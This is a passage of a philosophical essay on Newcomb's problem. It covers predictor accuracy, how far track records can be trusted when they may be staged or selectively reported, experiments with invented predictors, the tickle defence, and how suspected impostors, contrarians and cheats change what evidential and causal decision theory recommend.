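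Gallow lowers the predictor's reliability to Nozick's own figure of about 60 per cent. In Gallow's version, an evil genius has given you a sealed envelope with a cheque in it, and you must decide whether to hand over £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and £1,000 if she predicted that you would not. She is equally reliable whether people pay or not. Under EDT, paying has an expected payoff of £599,400 and refusing has one of £400,600. Gallow reports that some people advise paying and others advise keeping the money, so he evidently thinks 60 per cent is enough for a real dispute.

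People who would take both boxes at 0.6 probably already find the dominance argument persuasive, and doubt it only when the predictor is nearly perfect. The way people value money is a less likely explanation of Nozick's presumption. Someone who follows EDT could take both boxes at 0.6 only if $1,000 were worth more than a third as much to her as a million, and few people value money that way.

The number may not be the only source of that doubt. Maitzen and Wilson consider the suggestion that the problem could drop the predictor and stipulate that the box is probably full if the chooser one-boxes and probably empty if she two-boxes. They reply that she needs some reason to believe this while also believing that her choice has no effect on the box, and that the story about prediction is meant to provide one. They add that some people who sympathise with one-boxing have no sympathy for the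 idea of giving up smoking when a gene causes both the habit and the disease. The probabilities can be the same in both cases, so if these people are consistent, something about being predicted matters to them beyond the strength of the correlation.

High accuracy makes it harder for choosers to think themselves exceptions, since few people can believe that they belong to a special 0.01 per cent. Moderate accuracy makes the case more like decisions that people actually face, which is why Neal recommends it. But no accuracy above the threshold can settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because each theory's recommendation stays the same throughout that range.

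### The infallible predictor

At maximum reliability, r1 and r2 are both 1, so one-boxing is certain to bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Some authors treat this limit as a special case. According to Wikipedia's article on the problem, Nozick defended one-boxing at this limit and two-boxing in every other case.

The dominance argument compares four outcomes, and an infallible predictor seems to rule out two of them. Nobody will take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find it empty. The chooser therefore appears to be picking between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the extra $1,000 that two-boxers cite appears to be impossible to get.

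However, "cannot happen" may mean either that the chooser is certain it will not happen or that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently. Ahmed uses the first sense in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), where an infallible predictor is one who is certainly correct as things actually are. The contents of the box can still be fixed. If the chooser is certain that she will take one box, and therefore that it is full, she can still believe that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both. According to CDT, she should take both, just as she should if the predictor were right 99 per cent of the time.

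Ahmed argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that the thought reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. Psychologists have found an effect that would fit this description, in which people tend to give more weight to a change from 99 to 100 per cent than to an equal change in the middle of the scale. EDT already values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000 when the predictor is 99 per cent reliable, so the last step changes little. For CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at both levels, so neither theory gives a reason to change one's choice when the predictor becomes infallible.

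The second sense of "cannot happen" does change the answer, because it brings in a different belief about causes. Wolpert and Benford report that some philosophers argue perfect prediction would amount to a time machine, with the future choice causing the past prediction. A CDT agent who believed this would take one box. But her reason would be the causal belief, which she might also hold about a predictor who was sometimes wrong. Nozick set backward causation aside in his original paper.

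Newcomb thought backward causation faced a special difficulty. Suppose the predictor writes down a whole number, and the chooser gets the million only if the number is prime. It seems absurd that a choice today could make a number prime. In Gardner's column, Nozick defended believers in backward causation against this objection. On their view, the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number is prime.

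Whether a perfect predictor is possible is a separate question. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, wrote to Gardner that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes before the decision, and that it could not collect this information without something faster than light. Wolpert and Benford cite a proof that any prediction algorithm fails on at least one task, but they do not claim that this rules out success in Newcomb's problem.

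Even if such a predictor existed, r1 and r2 would equal 1 in the chooser's calculation only if she were certain it was infallible. Neal doubts that anyone could be certain of this, and the doubt is well founded, since she might have misunderstood the rules, misremembered the predictor's record or been deceived about it. If she allows one chance in a million that the prediction is wrong, EDT values one-boxing at $999,999 and two-boxing at $1,001, and she faces the ordinary problem with a very good predictor. If Neal is right, someone who would take one box only when certain of the prediction would take both boxes with every predictor she could meet.

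## What a track record shows, and whether it applies to you

A chooser usually cannot examine the predictor. At best she has a record of its past predictions, from which she must estimate r1 and r2, the probabilities that it is right about her if she takes one box and if she takes both. Her estimate could be wrong because the record is incomplete or falsified, or because the record, though accurate, covers people unlike her.

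### From a run of successes to a probability

In an online discussion of how someone could come to believe in Omega, one participant imagined a human predictor called James Omega, who offers people Newcomb's problem with money from philosophy departments. He watches each person for a day before making his prediction. He has correctly predicted the choices of 300 people, including both philosophers and laypeople, without a single error. Respected outsiders have checked that nobody changes the boxes after the choice. The participant put the chance that his next prediction would be right at 301/302, or about 99.7 per cent.

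That figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, on two assumptions: that every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the first trial, and that all the trials, including the next one, are independent and alike.

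The first assumption is generous to the predictor. It implies that, before you have seen any predictions, a stranger has a one in a hundred chance of being more than 99 per cent accurate. Few people believe this of strangers who claim to foresee their choices.

The rule can also hide a gap in the record. If all 300 of James Omega's subjects took both boxes, he has never shown that he can recognise a one-boxer. A chooser who applies Laplace's rule to each kind of subject separately gets 301/302 for r2 but only 1/2 for r1, because the rule gives 1/2 when there have been no trials. EDT then values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at about $4,300. It recommends one box because of an assumed accuracy for one-boxers, although the record contains none. A useful record needs many choosers of both kinds.

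### Lucky guessers and missing failures

Laplace's rule doesn't account for how the chooser came to hear about the trials. Suppose a million people each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 1,048,576, so about one of them will do it. If newspapers write only about that person, a reader who applies Laplace's rule will put the chance of a 21st success at 21/22, or about 95 per cent, when it is still 50 per cent.

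Seeing the predictions come true yourself does not remove the problem. A swindler could write to 1,048,576 people, telling half that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall. After each result, he writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After 20 rounds, one person has received 20 correct forecasts in a row, all in advance. That person has seen every forecast sent to them, but the wrong ones all went to other people.

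Pure luck cannot explain much longer runs. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that about once in 10^30 attempts, so even a billion such guessers would almost certainly not produce such a record. But a guesser who decides which trials to report can play about 200 times, hide the failures and have about 100 successes to show. The chooser therefore needs to know how many trials there were in total.

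### A record that somebody staged

Suppose the chooser hears of 100 successes in 100 trials and considers three hypotheses. A genuine predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. A staged predictor has invented the results or rigged the trials, so the record is bound to look perfect. A guesser tosses a coin and reports the results honestly. Before hearing the record, she gives the genuine predictor one chance in a million, the odds Quiggin offered against such a being. She gives the staged predictor one chance in a thousand and the guesser the remaining probability.

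To apply Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of this record if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Chance of 100 reported successes | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.000001 | 0.366 | 0.0004 |
| Staged | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9996 |
| Guesser | 0.998999 | about 10^−30 | less than 10^−27 |

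The record rules out guessing, which was almost certainly the explanation before the trials. It also raises the probability of a genuine predictor from one in a million to about one in 2,700. But a staged predictor, which was 1,000 times likelier than a genuine one before the trials, is now about 2,700 times likelier. This is because staging would be certain to produce a perfect record, whereas a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 predictions right in a row.

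A longer unbroken record makes staging even more likely. After 1,000 reported successes, staging is about 23 million times as likely as a genuine predictor, because a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy should have failed about ten times by then. If she had assumed that genuine predictors never fail, the ratio would have stayed at 1,000 to one however long the record grew. An occasional failure would make the record more believable, but swindlers can work this out too. If one swindler in ten reports exactly one failure in 100 to seem realistic, staging is still about 270 times as likely after a record of 99 successes and one failure.

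I chose these priors only to illustrate the point, and somebody who thinks fraud is rarer will get a smaller ratio.

But if she began by thinking a staged record more likely than a genuine predictor, no flawless record of this kind, however long, can reverse that judgment, because staging explains the record at least as well as genuine prediction does. If the record was staged, what she should choose depends on what the swindler puts in the box.

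### Evidence that could tell them apart

To tell the two hypotheses apart, the chooser needs evidence that is more likely if the predictor is genuine than if its record was staged. She can start by having the predictor seal each prediction in an envelope before the subject decides and give it to somebody she trusts, who opens every envelope afterwards. This prevents the predictor from altering predictions or hiding failures, but the subjects might still be working for it. To guard against that, she can recruit the subjects herself from people the predictor has never met. She can also fix the number of trials in advance and keep the envelopes and boxes out of the predictor's reach.

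A swindler under these controls can only guess, so if the subjects divide evenly between one box and two, he is right half the time. A genuine predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, so each success multiplies the odds that the predictor is genuine by 1.98. If those odds start at 2,700 to one against, twelve successes in a row make the predictor more likely to be genuine than a swindler, and nineteen make it more than 150 times likelier.

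The controls have to be extremely good, however. Suppose that one swindler in a hundred could beat them, as a skilled conjuror might. After the same 12 successes, staging would still be about 30 times more likely than a genuine predictor. The trials would make a genuine predictor the more likely explanation only if she thought that fewer than about one swindler in 2,700 could beat her controls.

Nozick gave his chooser better evidence than hearsay, because the being had often correctly predicted her own choices. She knows she is not a paid actor, but she would still have to rule out a cheat who acts after seeing her choose. Nozick added that many of the other people in the record were similar to her, so their results are more likely to apply to her.

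### Two invented predictors

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) staged a predictor in an experiment. They gave a version of Newcomb's problem to 40 participants who had just answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the instructions, which Neal reproduces, participants read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Participants also read that 92 per cent of the people who chose only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of those who chose both. They had to tell the person in charge their choice before pressing a key to see the result, so that the program could not change its guess.

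With those figures, EDT values one-boxing at 230 points and two-boxing at 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 65 per cent took one box. The program did not exist, and its whole record was invented. The precaution about the key could not reveal this, because it guarded only against a late change of prediction.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests that the participants were arguably rational to believe that the program had predicted their choice. Neal thinks the belief was not well founded, and that participants may not have bothered to be sceptical with only about a dollar at stake. A program that finds patterns in people's answers is much less exotic than Omega, so participants could reasonably have started by giving it far better odds than one in a million. But they had only the experimenters' word for the record, and anyone who knew that psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects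 had reason to doubt it.

A real program might have done reasonably well. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky tested the rule on the same 40 sets of answers they used to choose it. If the figures were correct, EDT would still recommend taking one box, with an expected 175 points against 92.5 for taking both.

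Shafir and Tversky attributed one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they do not really believe they can influence. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives some support to a simpler explanation, that many one-boxers believe their choice affects the earlier prediction. Most participants in its first study took one box, but most took both in a second study that did more to rule out backward causation. A track record alone does not show why the predictor succeeds, so it cannot rule out this belief.

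In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave participants no track record before their first choice. Across four online studies with 1,305 people, they presented an AI system as the predictor, although it made no real predictions. In the first two studies, Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if the system had supposedly predicted one-boxing. In these studies, 41 to 45 per cent of participants took one box, compared with 15 to 26 per cent when a random device supposedly filled Box B.

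Participants in the second study estimated the system's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. With these sums, EDT recommends taking one box only if the accuracy is above 66.7 per cent, so at that estimate both theories recommend taking both boxes. Some participants may have trusted the system enough for EDT to recommend one box. But one-boxers did not rate it significantly more accurate than two-boxers did, so confidence in the predictor does not seem to explain who took one box and who took both.

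In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For one group, the system predicted two-boxing every time, so anyone who took one box found it empty. In the last round, 30.6 per cent of this group still took one box. Others had switched to taking both, which made the prediction correct more often. Over the whole study, accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent although the predictions never changed. A predictor's record can therefore improve because people adapt to it, even if its skill stays the same.

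### A real record that begins with a false one

Neal's own scheme would produce a predictor with real skill, but only after some deception. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. Four yes-or-no traits give 16 categories. The predictor then estimates what fraction of each category takes one box and uses those fractions to predict what new participants will do.

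One of Neal's numerical examples has only two categories of people. Suppose the categories are carriers and non-carriers of a gene variant, and 20 per cent of people carry it. Of the carriers, 55 per cent take one box, and of the non-carriers, 5 per cent do. The obvious method is to predict one box for every carrier and two for everybody else. This correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. Neal wants the two figures to be equal, so he has the predictor also predict one box for a random 13.9 per cent of non-carriers. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group, far above the 50.05 per cent above which EDT recommends taking one box.

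It is hard to find out how many people in each category take one box. Asking them what they would do is unreliable, because people often act differently when the money is real. So before the predictor has any skill, it must watch the choices of people who believe it is skilled. Neal suggests bribing others to pose as past participants and say it was right about them. If the resulting data let it predict as accurately as it falsely claimed, it can start making real predictions. If not, it must deceive a new group with a lower claim.

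Neal admits that this search could fail. People told that the accuracy is 0.7 might be predictable with an accuracy of only 0.65, people told 0.65 might be predictable with only 0.6, and so on down to guesswork. He thinks this is unlikely because people who trust the predictor less aren't necessarily harder to predict.

The first participants in the real trials may also need false evidence, until there are enough true results to show to later ones. Later participants would then have a true belief based on true evidence, but they would need a way to distinguish their situation from that of people the predictor deceived earlier with much the same story. Neal suggests that the predictor might offer guarantees of authenticity, but a careful participant would have little reason to accept them without something like the controlled trials described above.

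### When the chooser is not typical

Suppose now that the record is complete and honest. It still consists of other people's choices, and the chooser knows many things about herself that may set her apart from them. Neal's condition (k) requires that none of this knowledge affect how likely the prediction is to be correct, given what she does. Write C for a correct prediction, A1 and A2 for taking one box and two, B for everything the chooser knows, and R for the predictor's accuracy with people in general. The condition is

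Pr(C | A1 and B) = Pr(C | A2 and B) = R.

B might include that she lives in Paris, that she hated her decision theory course, or that she is initially inclined to take one box. EDT uses her probabilities given all of this. She can put the predictor's published accuracy directly into the formula only if the condition holds.

A story in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) shows how the condition can fail. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, interviews the contestants on a game show. The first contestant, a single working parent, takes one box and wins $1,000,000. Cassandra asks the second contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. The student's classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves muttering that she would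 have got nothing if she had taken only that one.

The story appears in an argument for one-boxing, but Neal thinks the student was right. She knew that Cassandra had asked only about philosophy, and she could see from her classmates' reaction that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. So before she chose, she could work out that the box was empty. Taking only that box would not have been evidence that it was full, so EDT also recommends taking both.

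Viger and colleagues agree that a player should take both boxes if the predictor has just made lucky guesses. Their argument is about predictors who succeed because a player's psychology leads to both the prediction and the choice. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop short will not hit the ball well. In the same way, they argue, a rational player cannot separate her final choice from the state of mind that the predictor examined.

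The golf analogy holds only if the prediction depends on the features of this player's thinking that determine her choice. A success rate that is no accident isn't enough. Cassandra's success with philosophy students is no accident, since their training leads most of them to take both boxes. But she makes the same prediction for every philosophy student, including the rare one who takes one box.

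If the student, like Neal's newcomer from military intelligence, did not know what philosophers think, her choice could be evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and therefore of what was predicted. But she would still have to believe that she is a typical philosophy student.

### Knowing too much about the method

A chooser who knows her category and the rule for it learns nothing about the box from her own choice. The predictor names "one box" for her category with some fixed probability, and this is the probability that her box is full whichever act she performs. The gene example shows how much difference this makes to EDT:

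| What the chooser knows | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's accuracy, but not her own category | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| That she is a non-carrier, and the rule | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| That she is a carrier, and the rule | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

EDT recommends one box to a chooser who does not know her category, even though she can foresee that it would recommend both once she found out, whichever category she was in. The recommendation would change because her choice is evidence about her genes only until she finds out. Before then, she is 73 per cent likely to be a carrier if she takes one box and 11 per cent likely if she takes both. CDT does not take that evidence into account, so it recommends both boxes whether or not she knows her category.

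An intermediate case is a chooser who knows her category but not how its members usually choose. Neal calculates how likely she should think it is that the predictor is right about her, given that it uses two categories and has an overall accuracy of 0.7. If the categories are the same size and she knows nothing else that distinguishes them, the probability is also 0.7. If they contain 80 and 20 per cent of people, and she initially thought every rate of one-boxing was equally likely in each, the probability is about 0.72 if she is in the larger category and 0.63 if she is in the smaller.

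Stronger prior opinions about how each category behaves can produce much bigger departures. In Neal's most extreme case, a member of the smaller category should think the prediction 77 per cent likely to be correct if she takes one box and only 29 per cent likely if she takes both, so condition (k) fails. But the opaque box is still more likely to be full if she takes one box (77 per cent) than if she takes both (71 per cent), and with the standard payoffs EDT still recommends taking one. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree even when condition (k) fails.

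Neal suggests that a predictor who wants the condition to hold should keep its categories secret, or choose ones that participants know little about. This is a problem for a chooser who is worried about fraud, because learning more about the method helps her judge whether the predictor is genuine but may reduce how much she can infer about the box from her own choice. Sealed trials avoid this problem because they test the predictions without revealing the method.

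Randomising can also break the condition, as it did for the woman in Neal's example who decided to take one box with a probability of 80 per cent. But before she draws, the prediction still has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, Pr(C | B) = R, which this case satisfies. The overall success rate then applies to her, but it gives her no reason to take one box.

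Gallow describes a broader reason for thinking oneself an exception, which comes from the philosopher Reuben Stern. Stern suggests that people who think they should take both boxes should also think that the predictor may be unable to foresee their choice, at least to the extent that they choose as practical reason requires. Gallow replies that this matters only to EDT, since CDT recommends both boxes whether or not the choice is predictable. It is also risky to believe this about oneself, because many people in the record presumably thought their free decisions were beyond prediction, and the predictor was usually right about them.

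### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that self-knowledge could make every well-informed chooser an exception. His argument generalises the tickle defence, in which a smoker who notices the urge to smoke learns nothing further about his genes by lighting a cigarette. Khan (2023) sets out the steps in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. G is the trait that leads to both the prediction and the choice, and T is a full description of the chooser's beliefs and desires, which Eells called a "metatickle".

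1. The trait can affect her act A only through her beliefs and desires. Once these are given, the trait makes no difference: Pr(A | T and G) = Pr(A | T and not G).
2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so T is certain for her and can be dropped: Pr(A | G) = Pr(A | not G).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so Pr(G | A) = Pr(G | not A), and her act is no evidence of the trait.
4. The prediction is connected to her act only through the trait. Her act is therefore no evidence of the prediction either, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

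The first step is doubtful in Newcomb's problem. The participants all want more money and believe the same things about the boxes, so they may differ in the rule they use to decide. A predictor could detect a trait that inclines people towards EDT or CDT. Eells answered that such a trait would not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal objects that this assumes people never make mistakes about decision theory, when the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people make them and persist for decades. This objection holds whichever side is wrong, and a predictor could exploit the difference between the two sides.

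The second step assumes that the chooser knows her own mind completely. Eells also had a version in which she comes to know it as she deliberates. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), she leans towards one choice, recalculates given that leaning, adjusts it and repeats. As she becomes surer of taking one box, she also becomes surer that it is full, and the extra $1,000 starts to look worth taking. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* objects to a similar argument of Ahmed's about smoking. Her act can still be evidence until she is certain what she will do, and by then she has already decided. Khan reports a later repair by Simon Huttegger, who models how deliberation could gradually remove the evidential link, so that EDT ends up recommending both boxes, but shows that the method does not reliably reconcile EDT and CDT in other problems.

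Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for smoking but does not think it resolves Newcomb's problem. According to Neal, Ahmed holds that people who face the problem have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who faces it. Someone who notices a revealing inclination in herself is therefore not in a true Newcomb problem. Ahmed thought Shafir and Tversky's participants were in this situation, because he supposed they believed the program worked by identifying what caused their initial inclinations. Since they knew their inclinations, under EDT they should then have taken both boxes. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants believed the program worked that way.

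A sufficiently detailed record could settle such a dispute. For example, 1,000 choosers could write down their first inclination after the predictor has filled the box, then think the matter over before choosing. The predictor might detect only first inclinations, or it might foresee final choices directly, with some errors.

| First inclination | Final choice | People | Found the million if the predictor detects inclinations | Found the million if the predictor foresees final choices |
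|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| One box | Both boxes | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Both boxes | One box | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 450 | 0 | 45 |

Each predictor correctly predicts 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. With the first, a chooser who feels inclined to take one box can be sure the million is there, so EDT tells her to take both. With the second, she has a 90 per cent chance of finding the million if she takes one box and a 10 per cent chance if she takes both, so EDT tells her to take one. She could tell which predictor she faces only from the results for people who changed their minds.

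## Impostors and cheats in Newcomb's problem

Whether someone who suspects fraud has a reason to take both boxes depends on the kind of fraud she suspects. If she thinks the supposed predictor ignores her choice, she has a reason to take both, since the small box at least holds real money. If she thinks he secretly watches her choose and fills the opaque box to match, she has a reason to take only the opaque box, even under CDT, which usually recommends taking both.

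### The impostor

Suppose first that an impostor's box has nothing to do with the choice. Let i be the chance that she faces an impostor, and q the chance that an impostor's opaque box holds the million anyway. A genuine predictor has the same reliability, R, for both kinds of chooser. With M for the prize and K for the sure sum, as before, EDT compares these expected payoffs:

- One box: (1 − i)RM + iqM
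- Both boxes: K + (1 − i)(1 − R)M + iqM

The last term is the same in both lines, so it makes no difference whether impostors are generous or mean. EDT recommends one box when

(1 − i)(2R − 1) > K/M.

With the standard sums and R = 0.99, this holds as long as i, her probability that the predictor is an impostor, is below about 0.999. Above that, EDT favours taking both boxes. The threshold is so high because taking one box loses her only $1,000 if the predictor is an impostor, but has an expected value $979,000 higher than taking both if the predictor is genuine. She breaks even if one claimant in 980 is genuine.

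With a smaller prize, a smaller chance of imposture is enough for EDT to recommend taking both boxes. The table gives the chance above which it does so. Mackie cut the prize to $10,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse.

| Reliability of a genuine predictor | Prize of $1,000,000 | Prize of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.90% | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 99.88% | 87.5% |
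| 0.6 | 99.50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 99.00% | 0% |

The staged record of 100 successes left her with about a 1 in 2,700 chance that the predictor was genuine, so EDT recommends taking both boxes if a swindler would ignore her choice when filling them. Two successes in the sealed trials would reverse that recommendation, even though she would still think the predictor much more likely to be fake than genuine.

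The formula assumes that the player's choice is not evidence about whether she faces an impostor. That could be false if swindlers pick their victims. An impostor who leaves every opaque box empty saves $1,000 whenever a player believes him and takes only that box, so he has a motive to approach trusting people, who may be more likely to do so. Suppose that 99.8 per cent of the one-boxers who hear Omega's speech hear it from such an impostor, but only 80 per cent of the two-boxers do. EDT then values one-boxing at $1,980 and two-boxing at $3,000. If the figure were 99.8 per cent for both groups, EDT would recommend one-boxing.

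UDT has the same threshold as EDT here. Before meeting anyone, a UDT agent might give probability g to meeting a genuine predictor and s to meeting an impostor who looks just like one. A policy of taking one box then gains g(2R − 1)M in expectation and costs (g + s)K. Dividing both amounts by g + s gives EDT's condition, with i = s/(g + s). The condition depends on what share of such meetings are genuine, not on how rare the meetings are.

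CDT recommends both boxes at every value of i, because the choice affects neither an impostor's box nor a genuine predictor's.

### The contrarian

A contrarian is a rival predictor who reverses Omega's rule and fills the box only for people it expects to take both. If it recites Omega's speech, it is a fraud of a more harmful kind than the impostor, because one-boxing now costs the player a probable million as well as the $1,000. Let c be the chance that she faces a contrarian as reliable as Omega, and suppose that otherwise she faces Omega. EDT recommends one box when

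(1 − 2c)(2R − 1) > K/M.

At R = 0.99, the switch comes at c = 0.4995 with the standard sums and at about 0.45 with Mackie's smaller prize.

If she may be facing any of the three figures, with a chance g of a genuine predictor and c of a contrarian, one-boxing is better when (g − c)(2R − 1) > K/M. The chance of an impostor only weakens the case for one-boxing, but any chance of a contrarian cancels an equal chance of Omega. If she is 98 per cent sure of an impostor, the better choice therefore depends on how the remaining 2 per cent is divided. If it is 1.5 per cent for Omega and 0.5 per cent for a contrarian, one-boxing is better by $8,800. If the split is reversed, two-boxing is better by $10,800.

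Quiggin thought a being who rewards greed was as likely as one who punishes it. If the being in front of him were still equally likely to be either, g would equal c, and EDT would agree with his decision to take both boxes. But a trustworthy record of rich one-boxers is strong evidence against a contrarian who followed its own rule in the past, because that contrarian would have made two-boxers rich instead. The record doesn't rule out a contrarian who behaved like Omega with everybody else, but a player would need some special reason to expect one.

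CDT again recommends both boxes throughout, since a contrarian also fills the box in advance.

### The cheat

A cheat puts a million in the opaque box or takes it out after the player has chosen, so that the contents match the choice.

Let h be the chance of cheating, and p the chance that the box is already full if nobody cheats. CDT's expected payoffs are:

- One box: hM + (1 − h)pM
- Both boxes: K + (1 − h)pM

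The terms in p cancel, and CDT recommends one box when

h > K/M.

With the standard sums, one-boxing is better on average if the chance of cheating is above one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, it is better by $9,000. With Mackie's $10,000 prize, the chance has to exceed one in ten. The chooser doesn't need to know whether the supposed predictor has any skill when he isn't cheating.

Under EDT, a cheat counts as a predictor who is always right, so suspecting cheating strengthens the case for taking one box. If the performer either cheats or guesses by tossing a coin, EDT's threshold is also h > K/M, so the two theories agree at every level of suspicion.

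If all four figures are possible, EDT recommends one box when h + (g − c)(2R − 1) > K/M, while CDT's condition is still just h > K/M. The theories can swap their usual recommendations. Suppose she assigns a probability of 1 per cent to a cheat, 5 per cent to a contrarian and the rest to an impostor. CDT recommends one box, because her choice might cause the million to be in the box and could not affect a contrarian's earlier decision. EDT recommends both, because taking one box would lower her expectation of a million from a contrarian by more than it would raise her expectation of one from a cheat.

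The philosopher Phyllis McKay also raises the suspicion of cheating in "Newcomb's problem: the causalists get rich" (2004). As Neal recounts, she first wondered whether a perfect record might give a player reason to think that her present choice influences the predictor's apparently past act. She found that backward causation "brings in a whole host of new problems", and considered cheating instead, which requires only a trapdoor or sleight of hand.

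One-boxers complain that CDT agents end up poor. But a CDT agent who suspects that someone will cheat by changing the box's contents to match her choice has a causal reason to take one box. She collects the million if she is right, and probably even if she is wrong, because a genuine predictor would have foreseen that her suspicion would lead her to take one box. The complaint still applies to a CDT agent who is certain that nobody will touch the box, since she takes both and expects to leave with $1,000.

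### The street magician

In an online discussion of a similar case, one participant imagined a two-boxer watching a street magician who predicts people's choices and consistently punishes those who take both boxes. This participant expected that even philosophers would then take one box. Another replied that a philosopher ought to realise the magician was cheating. A third asked why a smart person wouldn't think the same of Omega, since an onlooker would see exactly the same thing in both cases.

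The answer was that Omega can predict by definition, whereas magicians make their living by deception, so a sensible onlooker expects different things of them. This is a reasonable explanation of why people react differently, but it doesn't make the magician example a reason to take both boxes. If the magician cheats by matching the money to the choice, the onlooker should take one box under either decision theory, and so has less need to worry about which theory is right than someone facing Omega.

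The third participant also asked whether a run of matching results suggests that the next player should take one box or that the earlier players were in league with the magician. If they were accomplices, a stranger can't infer from their winnings what she will find, and the magician may well leave every stranger's box empty. If he really paid them and used sleight of hand to make the results match, he will probably do the same for her. So a player who has seen a friend she trusts walk away with the million should suspect accomplices less and sleight of hand more.

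Few cheats would willingly hand out a million dollars, which is a reason to expect impostors instead. The same participant avoided this difficulty by supposing that the magician plays with the house's money and earns more the more accurately he matches rewards to choices. The magician then has good reason to pay one-boxers, and to cheat if he can't predict.

The participant thought the reasoning for one-boxing might be the same for Omega and for this magician. Another participant objected that the choice directly causes the money to be there only if the predictor cheats, and someone replied that there is some causal link in both cases. That is true, but a last-minute change of mind would change what is in a cheat's box and not what is in a genuine predictor's. EDT gives the same advice for both if they are equally accurate, while CDT recommends one-boxing with a cheat and two-boxing with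 a genuine predictor.

### Whether suspicion of cheating changes the problem

Slezak correctly objects that McKay had no right to retell the story, at least for the problem as most authors intend it. For Neal, a problem is a genuine Newcomb's problem only if nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the prediction. A player who is certain of this has h = 0, and CDT tells her to take both boxes. Suspicion of cheating therefore can't settle what CDT, or rationality, requires when the problem is stipulated this way.

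But the stipulation has to be stronger than it looks. Neal allows players to ignore a possibility of error if they consider their evidence strong enough. Ignoring a small chance of cheating doesn't change EDT's recommendation, which that chance would only reinforce, but with the standard sums it can change CDT's. Someone who is 99.8 per cent sure that nobody will tamper with the box would ordinarily count as very confident, yet she gives cheating twice the probability needed to reverse CDT's advice. We might then be unable to tell from her choice of one box whether she accepts CDT.

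Authors can reduce this problem by offering a smaller prize. Neal notes that some use a prize only 100 or 10 times the sure sum, perhaps so that each dollar can plausibly have the same value to the player. At 10 times, CDT still recommends both boxes if the player thinks the probability of cheating is 9 per cent. EDT recommends one box if the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate, which is a modest requirement.

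Robert Heppe of Virginia, a reader who wrote to Gardner, claimed that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a game in which "the human moves first and openly". In a game with a cheat, the human really does move first and openly. Nozick applied his caution about clear and hard cases to Heppe's claim too. Heppe had to explain why the original problem seems harder than the open game without mentioning anything that could justify a different choice. His claim fails this test for anyone who accepts CDT, because the order of moves helps explain the difficulty and also changes what CDT recommends.

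*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) raises a more radical doubt about the stipulation. It starts from an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He can find no ordinary reason for this. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying the word. Keeping quiet then dominates, as two-boxing does, because the bill is either already in the envelope or not. Dummett thought it rational to say "Click!", and came to describe such cases as bringing about the past.

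Price and Liu suggest that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem can claim that declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box. If it does, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends one box too. They don't extend this to the example in which a gene causes both smoking and a disease, because people who gave up smoking to avoid the disease would get it just as often. But they argue that where one-boxers really would get rich, defenders of CDT may not simply assume that causation works in the usual way.

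On their view, a defender who insists that causes never come after effects must explain why that rule should govern rational action in such an unusual case. If she instead defines causes by what it is rational to do, she can't use causes to decide whether one-boxing is rational.

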